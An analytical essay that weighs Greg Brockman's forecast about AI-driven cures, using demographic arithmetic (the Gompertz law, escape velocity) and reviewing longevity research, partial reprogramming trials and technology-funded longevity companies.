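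The AI companies are newer to this. OpenAI has a specialised model for life scientists called GPT-Rosalind, as Spider's Web noted. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Science can drive breakthroughs in drug discovery. Any drug that researchers develop with either product will face the same trials as any other.

### Finding treatments that already exist

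Brockman has a better case when he talks about existing treatments. He said on the podcast *No Priors* that some diseases have a treatment, but the research on it is scattered across so many papers that patients and doctors can't find it in time. He thought an AI that understood a patient's condition could look up the matching research, and that this could have a practical effect in the short term, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI总裁布罗克曼：AI正成为人类攻克疾病的新变量* (2026).

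That page is also the source for Brockman's reported warning that new drugs still need safety assessment and clinical trials. The warning appears in the headline and summary that the page supplies to search engines, but not in the article itself. Brockman may well have said it on the podcast, but an editor could also have added it as background. Until someone checks the recording, the page is weak evidence that he said it.

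Matching patients to known treatments avoids most of the delays described above. If a drug is already on sale for one disease, a doctor can often prescribe it for another without waiting for a new approval. The matching also requires reading a great deal and noticing connections, which language models can clearly do.

Brockman said on the September podcast that his wife spent five years going from one specialist to another before doctors diagnosed a genetic disease that affects her whole body. He blamed a medical system so specialised that nobody puts the information together. In a Stratechery interview the same month, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said his interest in AI came from the hope that a machine with a deep understanding of many fields might solve problems that people can't. For medicine, this argument from breadth is stronger than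 the argument from mathematics, because missed diagnoses often result from a failure to connect facts that somebody already knows.

Some patients already seem to have benefited. Jornal 24 Horas links to the story of a gravely ill patient with a rare disease who was saved by a treatment that AI recommended. OpenAI describes Valius Sciences, a company that Sid Sijbrandij helped found after his rare bone cancer returned. It uses ChatGPT and detailed tumor measurements to look for existing or experimental drugs that might suit an individual patient. In its first eight months, it analysed the tumors of 15 clients and found possible treatments for all of them. Four were already receiving an experimental drug under an FDA procedure for single patients.

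Finding *possible* treatments for all 15 patients isn't very informative, however, since a broad enough search will nearly always find something. OpenAI does not report how many of the 15 got better. People are also more likely to share stories of recovery than of failure, so even a moving recovery can't show how often the method works.

The scale of use is easier to document. Brockman said in September that 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT questions about health. The same figure appears in 卜's summary of his Stratechery interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. He described separate products for ordinary users, doctors and hospitals, including a connection to Epic, whose software many hospitals use for patient records.

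With 300 million users, even rare effects involve a lot of people. If one in 100,000 users each week got a correct diagnosis that doctors had missed, 3,000 people a week would benefit, and if as many stayed at home because of false reassurance, they might come to harm. The number of users doesn't show whether either or both of these are happening.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, describes one of the first randomised trials of an AI assistant in clinical care. He also describes HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI built with more than 250 doctors and 49,000 grading criteria. HealthBench measures whether the model gives good answers, but only a trial in real clinics can measure whether doctors and patients then do anything better. Such trials can finish quickly, because researchers often find out within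 weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

### What could arrive by May 2028

An AI-assisted drug could be approved by May 2028, but a 2026 model would not have produced it. FDA reviews currently take 9.9 months on average, so a company hoping for approval by that date has to apply by about July 2027, and its drug must already be in the last stage of trials. If the FDA approves zasocitinib or a similar drug, Brockman could cite it as an AI-assisted drug on the market, but the approval would not be evidence of whether a model that is good at mathematics is also good at medicine.

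Regulators could speed up drug approvals by asking for less evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center expects drug companies to push for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional test of whether the drug works. If the FDA agreed, more drugs would reach patients before Brockman's deadline. But each approval would be weaker evidence that a drug works than it is today, so a count of approvals would be a poor way to judge the forecast.

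Encouraging trial results are close to certain, so they would prove little. If five AI-designed drugs finish Phase II during the window, and each independently has a 40% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Five drugs designed without AI would have the same probability at the same success rate. A rise in the success rate would be better evidence, but by a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need around 50 completed Phase II trials to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 60%.

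AI seems very likely to make a striking biological discovery in the laboratory before May 2028. Language models have already designed gene editors that outperformed natural ones, according to a 2025 study in *Nature*. OpenAI says that robotic laboratories, in which AI plans the experiments and machines carry them out, can shorten a cycle of designing and testing from months to days. A candidate drug for a major disease could also be named by May 2028, although Altman's hope of seeing this within a couple of years allows until about October 2028.

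Treatments for single patients can also be developed very quickly. In early 2025 a team from several institutions developed a CRISPR therapy for one infant in six months. OpenAI mentions this in its survey of AI and the life sciences but does not describe any role AI played. If AI can help doctors do the same for other children with rare mutations, that would reach patients within 18 months and be a good candidate for what Brockman called "real delivery". So would a trial in which AI helped patients like his wife get a diagnosis years sooner.

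Twelve to 18 months is too short for a current model to discover a cure for a common disease and for trials to show that it works. Brockman's caveat about time suggests that he knows this.

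## What it would take for death to become a choice

If AI led to a cure for every cancer, people in rich countries would live about three years longer on average. They would still age, and most would die of something else in their eighties or nineties. For death to become a choice, medicine would have to stop or reverse ageing. Even then, death would be optional only in a loose sense, because people who didn't age would still die in accidents. So Brockman's forecast about diseases could come true for several of them without bringing the end of death much closer.

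### Why curing diseases adds so few years

The death rate at a given age is the chance that a person of that age dies within the next year. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age:

$$h(x)=a\,e^{bx}$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the death rate at age *x*, *a* sets the overall level of risk, and *b* determines how fast the risk grows. In rich countries the rate doubles about every eight years, so *b* is (ln 2)/8, or about 0.087. If 1 in 20 people aged 80 die within a year, the Gompertz law gives about 1 in 48 at age 70 and 1 in 1,500 at age 30. (It does not describe childhood, and researchers disagree about whether death rates level off in extreme old age.)

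Suppose a cure prevents a share *c* of deaths at every age. Everyone then has the death rate that people Δ years younger had before the cure, where

$$\Delta=\frac{-\ln(1-c)}{b}=8\log_2\frac{1}{1-c}$$

Life expectancy, the average number of years people would live if today's death rates at each age stayed fixed, also rises by almost exactly Δ. Cancer causes roughly a fifth of deaths, so curing it (*c* = 0.2) would add 2.6 years. Halving all death rates would add eight years, and would require curing cancer, heart disease and stroke.

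Estimates from actual life tables are close to the formula's. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, a report by the US National Center for Health Statistics, estimates that eliminating cancer would have added more than three years to life expectancy at birth, and eliminating heart disease almost four. Cancer then caused about 23% of American deaths and heart disease about 30%, so the formula gives 3.0 and 4.1 years. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* estimates that eliminating cancer in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

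The gains are small because most of the people a cure saves are already old, and their risk of dying from other causes is high and doubles every eight years. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, compares this to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, where the moles are diseases that appear in greater numbers and at shorter intervals as people get older.

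Saving children has a much larger effect on life expectancy. If one baby in ten dies in its first year, preventing these deaths adds about eight years to life expectancy at birth, because each baby saved gains about 80 years, but if only one in 300 dies, it adds about three months. Rich countries made most of this gain during the twentieth century, so they cannot repeat it.

*Tragedy and delight* explains that slowing ageing, unlike curing diseases, would make age-related illness less common at every age. In the Gompertz law, a cure lowers the overall level of death rates (*a*), while slower ageing lowers the rate at which they rise with age (*b*). If death rates after age 30 doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, life expectancy would rise by about 35 years, more than four times the gain from halving every death rate.

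| Change | What happens to death rates | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cure for all cancers | Fall by a fifth at every age | 2.6 years longer |
| Cures for about half of all deaths | Fall by half at every age | 8 years longer |
| Cures for nine deaths in ten | Fall by 90% at every age | About 27 years longer |
| Ageing at half speed from age 30 | Double every 16 years | About 35 years longer |
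| No ageing | Stay at 1 in 2,000 a year | 2,000 more years on average |

### Ageless people would still die

The 1 in 2,000 in the last row is roughly the death rate of a healthy person in their late twenties. If ageing stopped and people kept that rate for good, the share still alive after *t* years would be

$$S(t)=e^{-t/2000}$$

The mean remaining life would be 2,000 years. The median would be shorter, about 1,390 years (2,000 × ln 2), because a minority of very long lives pulls up the mean. About 5% of people would die in the first century. Among eight billion ageless people, around four million would die every year, compared with about 60 million now.

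These people would die from accidents, violence, new infections and the few diseases that kill the young, and hardly any of them would have chosen to die. Assuming a constant death rate may also be too optimistic, because wars and pandemics kill many people at once, and someone who lived for 1,000 years would have to survive many of them.

National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) says that humans could theoretically live forever if their cells never grew old. Their death rate would also have to keep falling towards zero, because at any constant rate above zero, however low, everyone eventually dies. If the rate started at 1 in 2,000 a year and halved every century, about 93% of people would never die. But to keep halving it, people would have to keep making cars, buildings and governments safer forever, which medicine can't do.

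*Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who uses the term "medically immortal" for people whose bodies are immune to disease and ageing but who "can still be killed". These people could choose to die of old age by refusing the treatment. This is probably the most that Brockman could have meant by "death becoming a choice", and it would be an enormous change. Only people who could get the treatment would have that choice.

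### Longevity escape velocity

Medicine might not have to stop ageing all at once. Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, an early essay on the idea, argued for taking the prospect of extreme life extension seriously. The hope is that a first, imperfect treatment keeps people alive long enough to receive a better one, which keeps them alive until the next. Supporters call the necessary pace longevity escape velocity: medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. If *e*(*x*, *t*) is the remaining life expectancy of a person aged *x* at the death rates of year *t*, the condition is

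$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial t}\ge 1$$

The gain in life expectancy has to continue year after year, since one year's gain would only postpone death a little. It also has to be in the years that living people have left, so a fall in infant deaths doesn't count.

For a 30-year-old to gain a year of remaining life expectancy, death rates at all later ages must fall by about 8.3%. If they fell by that much every year, they would halve every eight years. This would exactly cancel the Gompertz rise, so people would face the same death rate each year as they aged. Over 40 years, medicine would have to cut death rates at each age to 1/32 of their starting level. The later reductions would presumably be harder, because the causes of death that are easier to prevent would already be gone.

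Even this pace would help the old much less than the young. An 80-year-old whose death rate stayed at 1 in 20 would live another 20 years on average, instead of about ten. A 30-year-old whose rate stayed at 1 in 1,500 would live another 1,500 years on average. At age 80, an 8.3% fall in death rates adds only about half a year of remaining life expectancy, so rates would have to fall about twice as fast to meet the formal definition.

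Actual progress is far slower. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied death rates in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, life expectancy at birth rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the annual gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women.

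Escape velocity is a gain of 365 days a year, so progress would have to be nearly seven times as fast for men and more than ten times as fast for women. (Gains in life expectancy at birth are not quite the right measure, but they are close enough for gaps this large.) The best long-run record is also well short, at about three months a year. James Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen at that pace for 160 years. Some people in the technology industry nevertheless expect escape velocity by about 2030.

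### The dispute over limits

Olshansky believes the era of fast gains is over. In 1990 he predicted that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85 years, and many researchers rejected this. In 2024 he and three colleagues returned to the question in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States.

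The researchers tested something more modest than living to 150, despite how the title sounds. By "radical life extension" they mean life expectancy rising by about three years per decade, as it did in rich countries for much of the twentieth century. The term more often means lengthening human life far beyond the range seen so far, but the slower pace would eventually produce such lifespans too. If it had continued, the team calculated, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would find these scenarios ridiculous.

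The team found that gains in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere. South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions, which Olshansky says is because they made most of their progress in the past 25 years. Across the ten populations, the average chance of living to 100 for a child born recently was 5.1% for girls and 1.8% for boys, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the longevity charity Lifespan.io. Hong Kong had the highest figures, 12.8% and 4.4%. In the United States they were 3.1% and 1.3%.

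The researchers also calculated how far death rates would have to fall to add one more year of life expectancy. Raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% reduction, close to the 8.3% that the Gompertz law gives. Their figure for raising women's from 88 to 89 is 20.3%, more than twice what the law gives. The reason for this gap is unclear, so the men's figure is safer to rely on.

The team says a life expectancy of 110 would require the "complete cure or elimination of most major causes of death". The Gompertz law supports this, since going from 88 to 110 would take 2.75 halvings of the death rate, which means preventing 85% of deaths at every age.

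The study's critics mostly accept the data. De Grey, who now runs a longevity research foundation, told Lifespan.io that the article gives solid evidence that lives won't get much longer without breakthroughs against ageing, but he objects that the title calls such breakthroughs implausible without giving any reason. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that the slow gains came from a medical industry that treated the symptoms of ageing rather than its causes. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), William Mair, who studies metabolism at Harvard, likewise describes the study as looking back at past advances.

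This objection is correct, because nobody in the data received a treatment that slowed ageing, so the data can't show what one would do. Olshansky and his colleagues concede this, writing that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity". But the critics have no data on such treatments in people either. The period from 1990 to 2019 also included the spread of statins, the sequencing of the human genome and many new cancer drugs, and life expectancy still rose more slowly at the end than at the beginning. Anyone who predicts a sharp break from this trend, as Brockman did if he meant the stronger claim about death, needs biological evidence for it.

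Bonnet and colleagues' regional figures are better evidence against a ceiling. Gains in life expectancy fell most in the regions with the shortest lives, whereas a biological limit should slow progress first where lives are longest. In the region with the highest male life expectancy at the time, the annual gain rose from 64 days in the 1990s to 96 in the 2010s. Bonnet and colleagues link the general slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, when almost nobody is near the limit of human life.

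The evidence for women is less encouraging. In the tenth of regions where women lived longest, their life expectancy rose by 60 days a year in the 1990s and 44 days a year in the 2010s. Women live longer than men, so a limit should appear in them first.

Matt Kaeberlein, a prominent researcher on ageing, told Lifespan.io that the natural maximum lifespan, without treating ageing, is probably 120 to 130 years for an individual and close to 100 for the average of a population. He thinks healthy habits and surroundings could add about two decades if everyone had them. This looks optimistic, since by the Gompertz law 20 extra years require death rates 82% lower at every age. Even the richest 1% of Americans, who presumably have most of the advantages that money can buy, had a life expectancy of only 87 for men and 89 for women in 2014.

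The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment of France, died in 1997 at 122. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that somebody already alive would reach 150. Austad says the 2024 study changes nothing, because both men always agreed that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Both men could turn out to be right, because the bet runs until 2150 and anyone who turns 150 before 2100 must have been at least 75 when Brockman spoke.

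### Partial reprogramming

The treatment that has attracted the most attention is meant to make old cells young again. Nearly all the cells in a body contain the same genes, but chemical marks on the DNA help determine which genes are active, which is why a nerve cell works differently from a skin cell. These marks change with age. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes returns an adult cell to an embryo-like state, from which it can become any kind of cell. He shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2012 (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*).

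A heart made of embryo-like cells would not beat properly. Researchers therefore try partial reprogramming, in which they switch on Yamanaka's four genes only briefly, hoping to return cells to a younger state without changing their type. Many leave out one of the four, c-MYC, because it can promote cancer.

In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard Medical School and its collaborators used the other three genes to regrow damaged optic nerve fibers in mice. The treatment also reversed vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Other teams have lengthened the lives of healthy mice with partial reprogramming (Лищук, 2026, *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*).

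Results on lifespan need careful reading, because researchers often measure the gain against the life an old animal has left. If a mouse that would have lived 30 months is treated at 28 months, doubling its remaining life adds only about 7% to the total. Some of the other experiments used mice with a disorder that resembles very fast ageing. A treatment that helps them may be correcting the disorder, and might do less for a normally ageing animal.

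The effects also vary widely between organs. In normally ageing mice, seven or ten months of repeated treatment worked better than one month, according to *Cell Reprogramming*, a review from November 2026. But the treatment lowered the age estimated from DNA marks mainly in the skin and kidneys, with no obvious effect in several other tissues. In the heart, a short treatment helped with repair, while a long one made cells lose their identity and damaged the heart's function. Rejuvenating a whole person might require a different dose for every organ, and an untreated organ could still kill the patient.

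Cancer is the other main worry. Sun-damaged skin often contains cells with mutations in p53, a gene that protects against cancer, and these cells are easier to reprogram than healthy ones. *Epigenetic Drivers of Skin Aging and the Potential of Cellular Reprogramming* warns that the treatment might therefore encourage the cells most likely to become tumors. The same review cites several recent mouse studies that found no increase in tumors, but mice live for only two or three years, and a slow cancer in a person might take much longer to appear.

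### The first people treated

Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, announced on 28 January that the FDA had allowed it to test partial reprogramming in people. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a harmless virus to carry the three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye. The genes work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can switch them off. In April an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, gave the first injection to a man in his early seventies who had lost about half his field of vision to glaucoma, National Geographic reports.

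In October the company presented results for three patients, 56 days after each had received an injection in one eye. None had a serious side effect. Two did better on a test of detecting lights across their field of vision, improving by more than four decibels at 28% or more of the points, according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* page. An independent safety board recommended tripling the dose.

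This is good news about safety, although 56 days is much too short to rule out cancer. It is weak evidence that the treatment works, because the trial has no placebo group and both patients and doctors know who received the drug. Patients often score better on a repeated vision test because they have learned how to take it, and readings from damaged parts of the eye vary widely between visits. The company will eventually treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, and the trial could last five years.

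If ER-100 worked perfectly, it would restore sight to people who had lost it, but it would add almost nothing to life expectancy, because glaucoma hardly ever kills anyone. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, the company's chief scientific officer, told Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, that the company is taking on age-related diseases one at a time and is "not looking at whole-body rejuvenation at this point".

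Sinclair is more ambitious and hopes that ER-100 will be a first step towards reversing ageing altogether. According to de Grey, he was more cautious in a 2004 radio debate, when he suggested that medicine could extend human lifespan only modestly, by perhaps 30%.

Kaeberlein told Ledford that reprogramming has "a big upside" if it is safe, but that the potential for catastrophic side effects is high. He thinks the eye is a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to kill the patient. A cancer biologist who co-wrote *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that anyone could reprogram all of an adult's cells without serious harm, because the parts of the body depend on one another so closely. There is no clinical evidence yet that any treatment rejuvenates a whole person, as *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* noted in September 2026.

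### Other drugs and the missing measure of ageing

There are candidates besides reprogramming. Silencing a single gene that affects how a worm responds to insulin can nearly double its life, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Researchers are also trying to clear out senescent cells, which have stopped working and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Rapamycin, a drug doctors give to transplant patients, has lengthened the lives of mice in repeated experiments. But people live about 30 times as long as mice and more than 1,000 times as long as these worms, so they may already have many of the protections that such treatments give to short-lived animals.

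Nobody has shown that any of these drugs slows ageing in people, partly because it would take so long to find out. If researchers gave 70-year-olds a drug that stopped ageing completely, it would prevent very few deaths in the first year, because an untreated group would have aged by only one year. Over five years, by the Gompertz law, about 12.3% of the untreated people would die, compared with about 10% of the treated ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need more than 5,000 volunteers.

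So even a drug that completely stopped ageing would save only about as many lives in a five-year trial as a cure for cancer. A drug that *reversed* ageing would be easier to recognize, because if it made 70-year-olds biologically 60, their death rate would immediately fall by 58%.

Trials could be much shorter if researchers could reliably measure how fast a person is ageing. The main candidates for this are ageing clocks, computer models that estimate a person's age from DNA marks or blood proteins. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes an attempt to use them in the trial of Insilico's AI-designed lung drug. Six protein clocks detected signs of a younger biological age.

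The drug may have produced this result by slowing ageing, or by treating the lung disease, which had made the patients' blood look older than it should. Garth points out that researchers still need to separate the two effects. Testing the drug in people without lung disease would help, because there would be no illness to treat.

Partial reprogramming is also hard to judge with clocks that read DNA marks, because the treatment changes those marks. A younger reading might mean that the cells are younger, or only that their marks have changed. Better eyesight in patients given ER-100 would be more convincing than any clock reading, but it would be evidence only about the eye.

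To show that an aging clock can stand in for survival, researchers would have to find a treatment that changes its readings and then follow the patients long enough to learn whether they also live longer. AI might suggest a better clock or drug within months, but the first such trial would still take years to show whether 70-year-olds who received the drug were dying less often.

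## Longevity ambitions in the technology industry

Brockman's remark was mild by the standards of his industry. Technology founders have funded research on ageing since at least 2013, and some have made equally large claims and set dates for them, whereas Brockman gave no date. None of the companies they fund has shown that a treatment makes people live longer.

### The companies

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, began funding Calico (short for California Life Company) in 2013. *Time* magazine asked on its cover whether Google could solve death, according to National Geographic. In 2014, Calico and the drug company AbbVie agreed to spend up to $1.5 billion on joint research, and later added more.

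Calico has mostly studied the basic biology of ageing. In 2018 its researchers reported on the lifespans of more than 3,000 naked mole-rats, burrowing rodents that can live for over 30 years. The adults' death rate was about 1 in 10,000 a day, or 3.6% a year, and it didn't rise with age, so at least one mammal seems to be an exception to the Gompertz law. Calico has had less success with medicines. In January 2025 a drug it had developed with AbbVie failed in a trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease.

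Altos Labs opened in 2022 with $3 billion, some of it reportedly from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. According to Longevity.Technology's *Is Altos Labs gearing up for clinical trials?*, the company works on cell rejuvenation in California and in Cambridge, England, and its scientists include Shinya Yamanaka, who discovered the genes used to reprogram cells. When Altos hired Joan Mannick as chief medical officer in August 2025, some observers guessed that trials in people were near.

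The most interesting result from Altos is unpublished. Lifespan Research Institute, a charity that promotes research on ageing, quotes a speaker who described mice that received repeated rejuvenation treatment and lived about 25% longer. "They still die, even though we keep adding the rejuvenation", the speaker said, and promised to know in detail by the end of the summer why about a thousand mice had died. The charity says that no results have appeared. A gain of 25% is large, but rapamycin has done about as well in some mouse experiments. If the description is accurate, repeated treatment postponed death in the mice but did not make it optional.

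Altos Labs has enough money to wait for results. Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* (2026) suggests that the company's recent search for publicity has little to do with raising money. Altos may instead be under pressure to show progress now that Life Biosciences, a much smaller company, has treated the first patients with partial reprogramming.

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, started NewLimit in 2021 with the investor Blake Byers and the biologist Jacob Kimmel, now its chief executive. The company uses AI and genetic screening to find combinations of transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) that make old cells behave like young ones. Kimmel expected it to take three or four years to find a combination for liver cells, but the company found one within months, according to Fierce Biotech's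 *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M*.

The resulting medicine carries genetic instructions for fewer than ten of these proteins into the liver. It improved regeneration in old livers and helped old mice tolerate alcohol, which left untreated old mice heavily sedated for hours. These results are evidence of better liver function, but they don't show that the mice live longer. NewLimit plans its first human trial, in patients with fatty livers, for 2027, although it originally expected to need more than a decade to get there. If the drug then spent the median 8.3 years in development, approval would come in about 2035.

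Investors are paying for that prospect well in advance. NewLimit, a company of around 50 people, raised $435 million in 2026, bringing the total of its rounds listed in pharmaphorum's *NewLimit raises $435m for liver trials, and other financings* to $715 million. Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $3.1 billion.

Sam Altman supplied the entire first $180 million for Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Joe Betts-LaCroix founded in 2021. Altman had first offered to pay Betts-LaCroix to study whether diluting blood plasma rejuvenates the body. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Betts-LaCroix was already planning a company on cellular reprogramming and autophagy, the process cells use to break down and recycle damaged parts, so Altman suggested combining the projects.

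Retro wants to add ten healthy years to human life. Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial* reports that the company gave its first drug to a volunteer in 2025. The drug, RTR242, is a pill meant to restart autophagy, and Alzheimer's disease is a likely first use. Choosing the disease and reaching that first dose took only 15 months, according to Retro Biosciences' *Next Phase* (2026). In May 2026 investors valued the company at $1.8 billion before their new investment. Retro did not say how much it had raised, though Greenfield (2025), in *Sam Altman-backed AI biotech announces $1 billion for its lofty goal*, had reported a target of $1 billion.

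Retro's goal of adding ten years to people's lives is ambitious. Under the Gompertz law, death rates would have to fall by 58% at every age to reach it. Alzheimer's accounts for roughly 4% of American deaths, so a perfect cure would add only about half a year. Retro would need many advances of that size, or one drug that slows ageing.

Bryan Johnson, who made more than $300 million from selling the payments company Braintree in 2013, now sells supplements and health programs through his company, Blueprint. He is also its main test subject, at a cost of about $2 million a year, according to TechSpot's *Longevity-obsessed millionaire Bryan Johnson wonders whether his bid to live forever* (2026). His regimen has included 54 supplements a day and plasma from his teenage son.

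Johnson takes dozens of treatments at once, with no control group, so he can't find out which of them work. He stopped taking rapamycin after skin infections and other side effects. In July 2026, weeks after doctors diagnosed him with an autoimmune disease of the stomach, he wondered in public whether he had taken "this whole longevity thing too far". The diagnosis isn't good evidence against his regimen, because he had already developed another autoimmune disease by age 21.

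The laboratory companies mostly begin with a particular disease, partly because regulators approve drugs for specific diseases. NewLimit's website gives the order as "Diseases, then longevity", and Altos denies being a longevity company. Any early successes will therefore resemble the medical progress in Brockman's forecast, but they will be little evidence of whether death could become a choice.

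The known funding of Calico, Altos, NewLimit and Retro probably comes to less than $10 billion over 13 years, while OpenAI was trying to raise at least $20 billion in a single round when Brockman spoke. National Geographic describes the longevity effort as approaching the scale of AI, which overstates the sums involved.

### OpenAI's experiment with Retro

OpenAI has itself worked on cell reprogramming. Its *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, a small language model trained mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and data on protein shapes. According to The Decoder, the model proposes new versions of a protein much as ChatGPT completes a sentence. Retro's scientists used it to redesign two of the four proteins that Yamanaka's genes produce. With the natural proteins, usually fewer than one cell in 1,000 converts to an embryo-like state, and the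 process can take three weeks or more.

The two proteins, SOX2 and KLF4, are chains of 317 and 513 amino acids. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 20⁸³⁰ possible pairs, or about 10¹⁰⁸⁰. Trial and error can cover only a tiny part of that range, and earlier researchers had mostly changed a few amino acids at a time. The model changed more than 100 amino acids in SOX2 on average, and over 30% of its proposals still outperformed the natural protein in human skin and connective-tissue cells. Conventional searches typically succeed less than 10% of the time.

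For KLF4, nearly half of the model's proposals improved on the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. Experts changing single amino acids by hand had found one improvement in 19 attempts.

Retro judged success by marker proteins that appear as a cell turns into a stem cell. The best combinations raised these markers more than 50-fold. In a further test on cells from three donors over 50, more than 30% of the cells showed key markers within seven days. The stem cells Retro grew had normal chromosomes and could develop into all three basic tissue layers of an embryo.

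The 50-fold figure probably overstates the new proteins' advantage. On day 10, cells with the new proteins already had plenty of the later markers, while the researchers could detect none in cells with the natural proteins. Dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge ratio, which would presumably shrink by the third week, once the natural proteins had had time to work. OpenAI doesn't say which day the figure refers to. The success rates of the model's proposals are better evidence of what the model contributed.

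These markers also measure *full* reprogramming, in which a cell loses its identity. That is useful for growing replacement tissue in a laboratory, but partial reprogramming in a living person has to avoid it. More efficient proteins might allow a shorter, gentler treatment, or they might push cells past the safe point sooner, and the experiment can't show which.

A test of DNA damage was more relevant to ageing. The researchers broke the cells' DNA with doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, and measured how many breaks remained. Cells with the redesigned proteins had fewer than cells with the natural ones, but OpenAI reports a statistically significant difference for only one of the two new combinations, with a *p*-value of 0.04. Correcting for the two comparisons would raise this to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The damage was also sudden and artificial, whereas an old person's cells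 have accumulated damage over decades.

OpenAI published the results in August 2025 and said they had held up across several donors, cell types and delivery methods. In its May 2026 announcement, Retro lists AI-assisted protein design among its strengths but doesn't mention the redesigned proteins, and RTR242 works in an unrelated way. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a personal interest in the project because he invested in Retro. OpenAI disclosed the investment and said its research team had set up the collaboration.

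This supports Brockman's argument better than any mathematical proof does, because an OpenAI model helped with a biological problem that people had failed to solve for years. But the problem was unusually well suited to AI, because Retro could check each proposal in a dish within days. Nobody can check a claim about how long people live that way.

### The predictions compared

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Stated reason |
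|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | 2001 | Life expectancy will rise by more than a year every year | 2011 | Advances in genetics, drug design and lab-grown organs |
| Kurzweil | June 2024 | Medicine will reach longevity escape velocity | Early 2030s | AI and ever cheaper computing will speed up medicine |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, perhaps doubling lifespan to 150 | Five to ten years after "powerful AI" | AI will run research itself; life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century |
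| Peter Diamandis, futurist | 2025 | Those who avoid dying before 2030 can benefit from escape velocity | After 2030 | Several technologies, with AI in the lead |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | The end of disease is within reach | About 2035 | AI can cut drug design from years to months |
| Elon Musk | 2026 | "Semi-immortality" is an extremely solvable problem | None | The whole body ages in step, so a program must control it |
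| Bryan Johnson | July 2026 | People may live to 500 | None reported | None reported |
| Greg Brockman, the forecast | November 2026 | Significant strides on curing diseases | May 2028 | AI is solving previously unsolved problems |
| Greg Brockman, the remark | November 2026 | Death becoming a choice is possible | None | The same |

Hassabis, unlike Brockman, gave a date for his ambitious claim, though with a "maybe". But he was talking about disease, and people without any disease in the ordinary sense would still become frail.

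Amodei's deadline, from the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, depends on when AI becomes powerful enough. He thought this could happen as early as 2026, so the earliest date for his compressed century of biology is 2031. If little has changed by then, he could say that powerful AI arrived later than 2026. His fairly detailed description of powerful AI, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, limits how far he could rely on this excuse.

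Amodei's historical argument for a lifespan of 150 is weak, because much of the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy came from fewer children dying. Without slowing ageing, raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 would require preventing 99.8% of deaths at every age. Slowing ageing is more plausible. If death rates after 30 doubled every 26 years instead of every eight, life expectancy would be about 150, but no treatment has done anything like this in people. He also wrote that there was no guarantee the further step to escape velocity was biologically possible.

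Musk's reasoning is worse. He points out that nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, TechSpot reports, and concludes that we are programmed to die and could change the program. But the tires on a car also wear out together without any program. Two arms share the same genes, blood supply and history, so they would age at the same rate even if ageing were only accumulated damage. Less similar organs do age at different speeds. Ovaries stop working decades before most other organs, and in 2023 a team at Stanford University estimated from blood proteins that nearly one in five adults had one organ ageing much faster than the rest.

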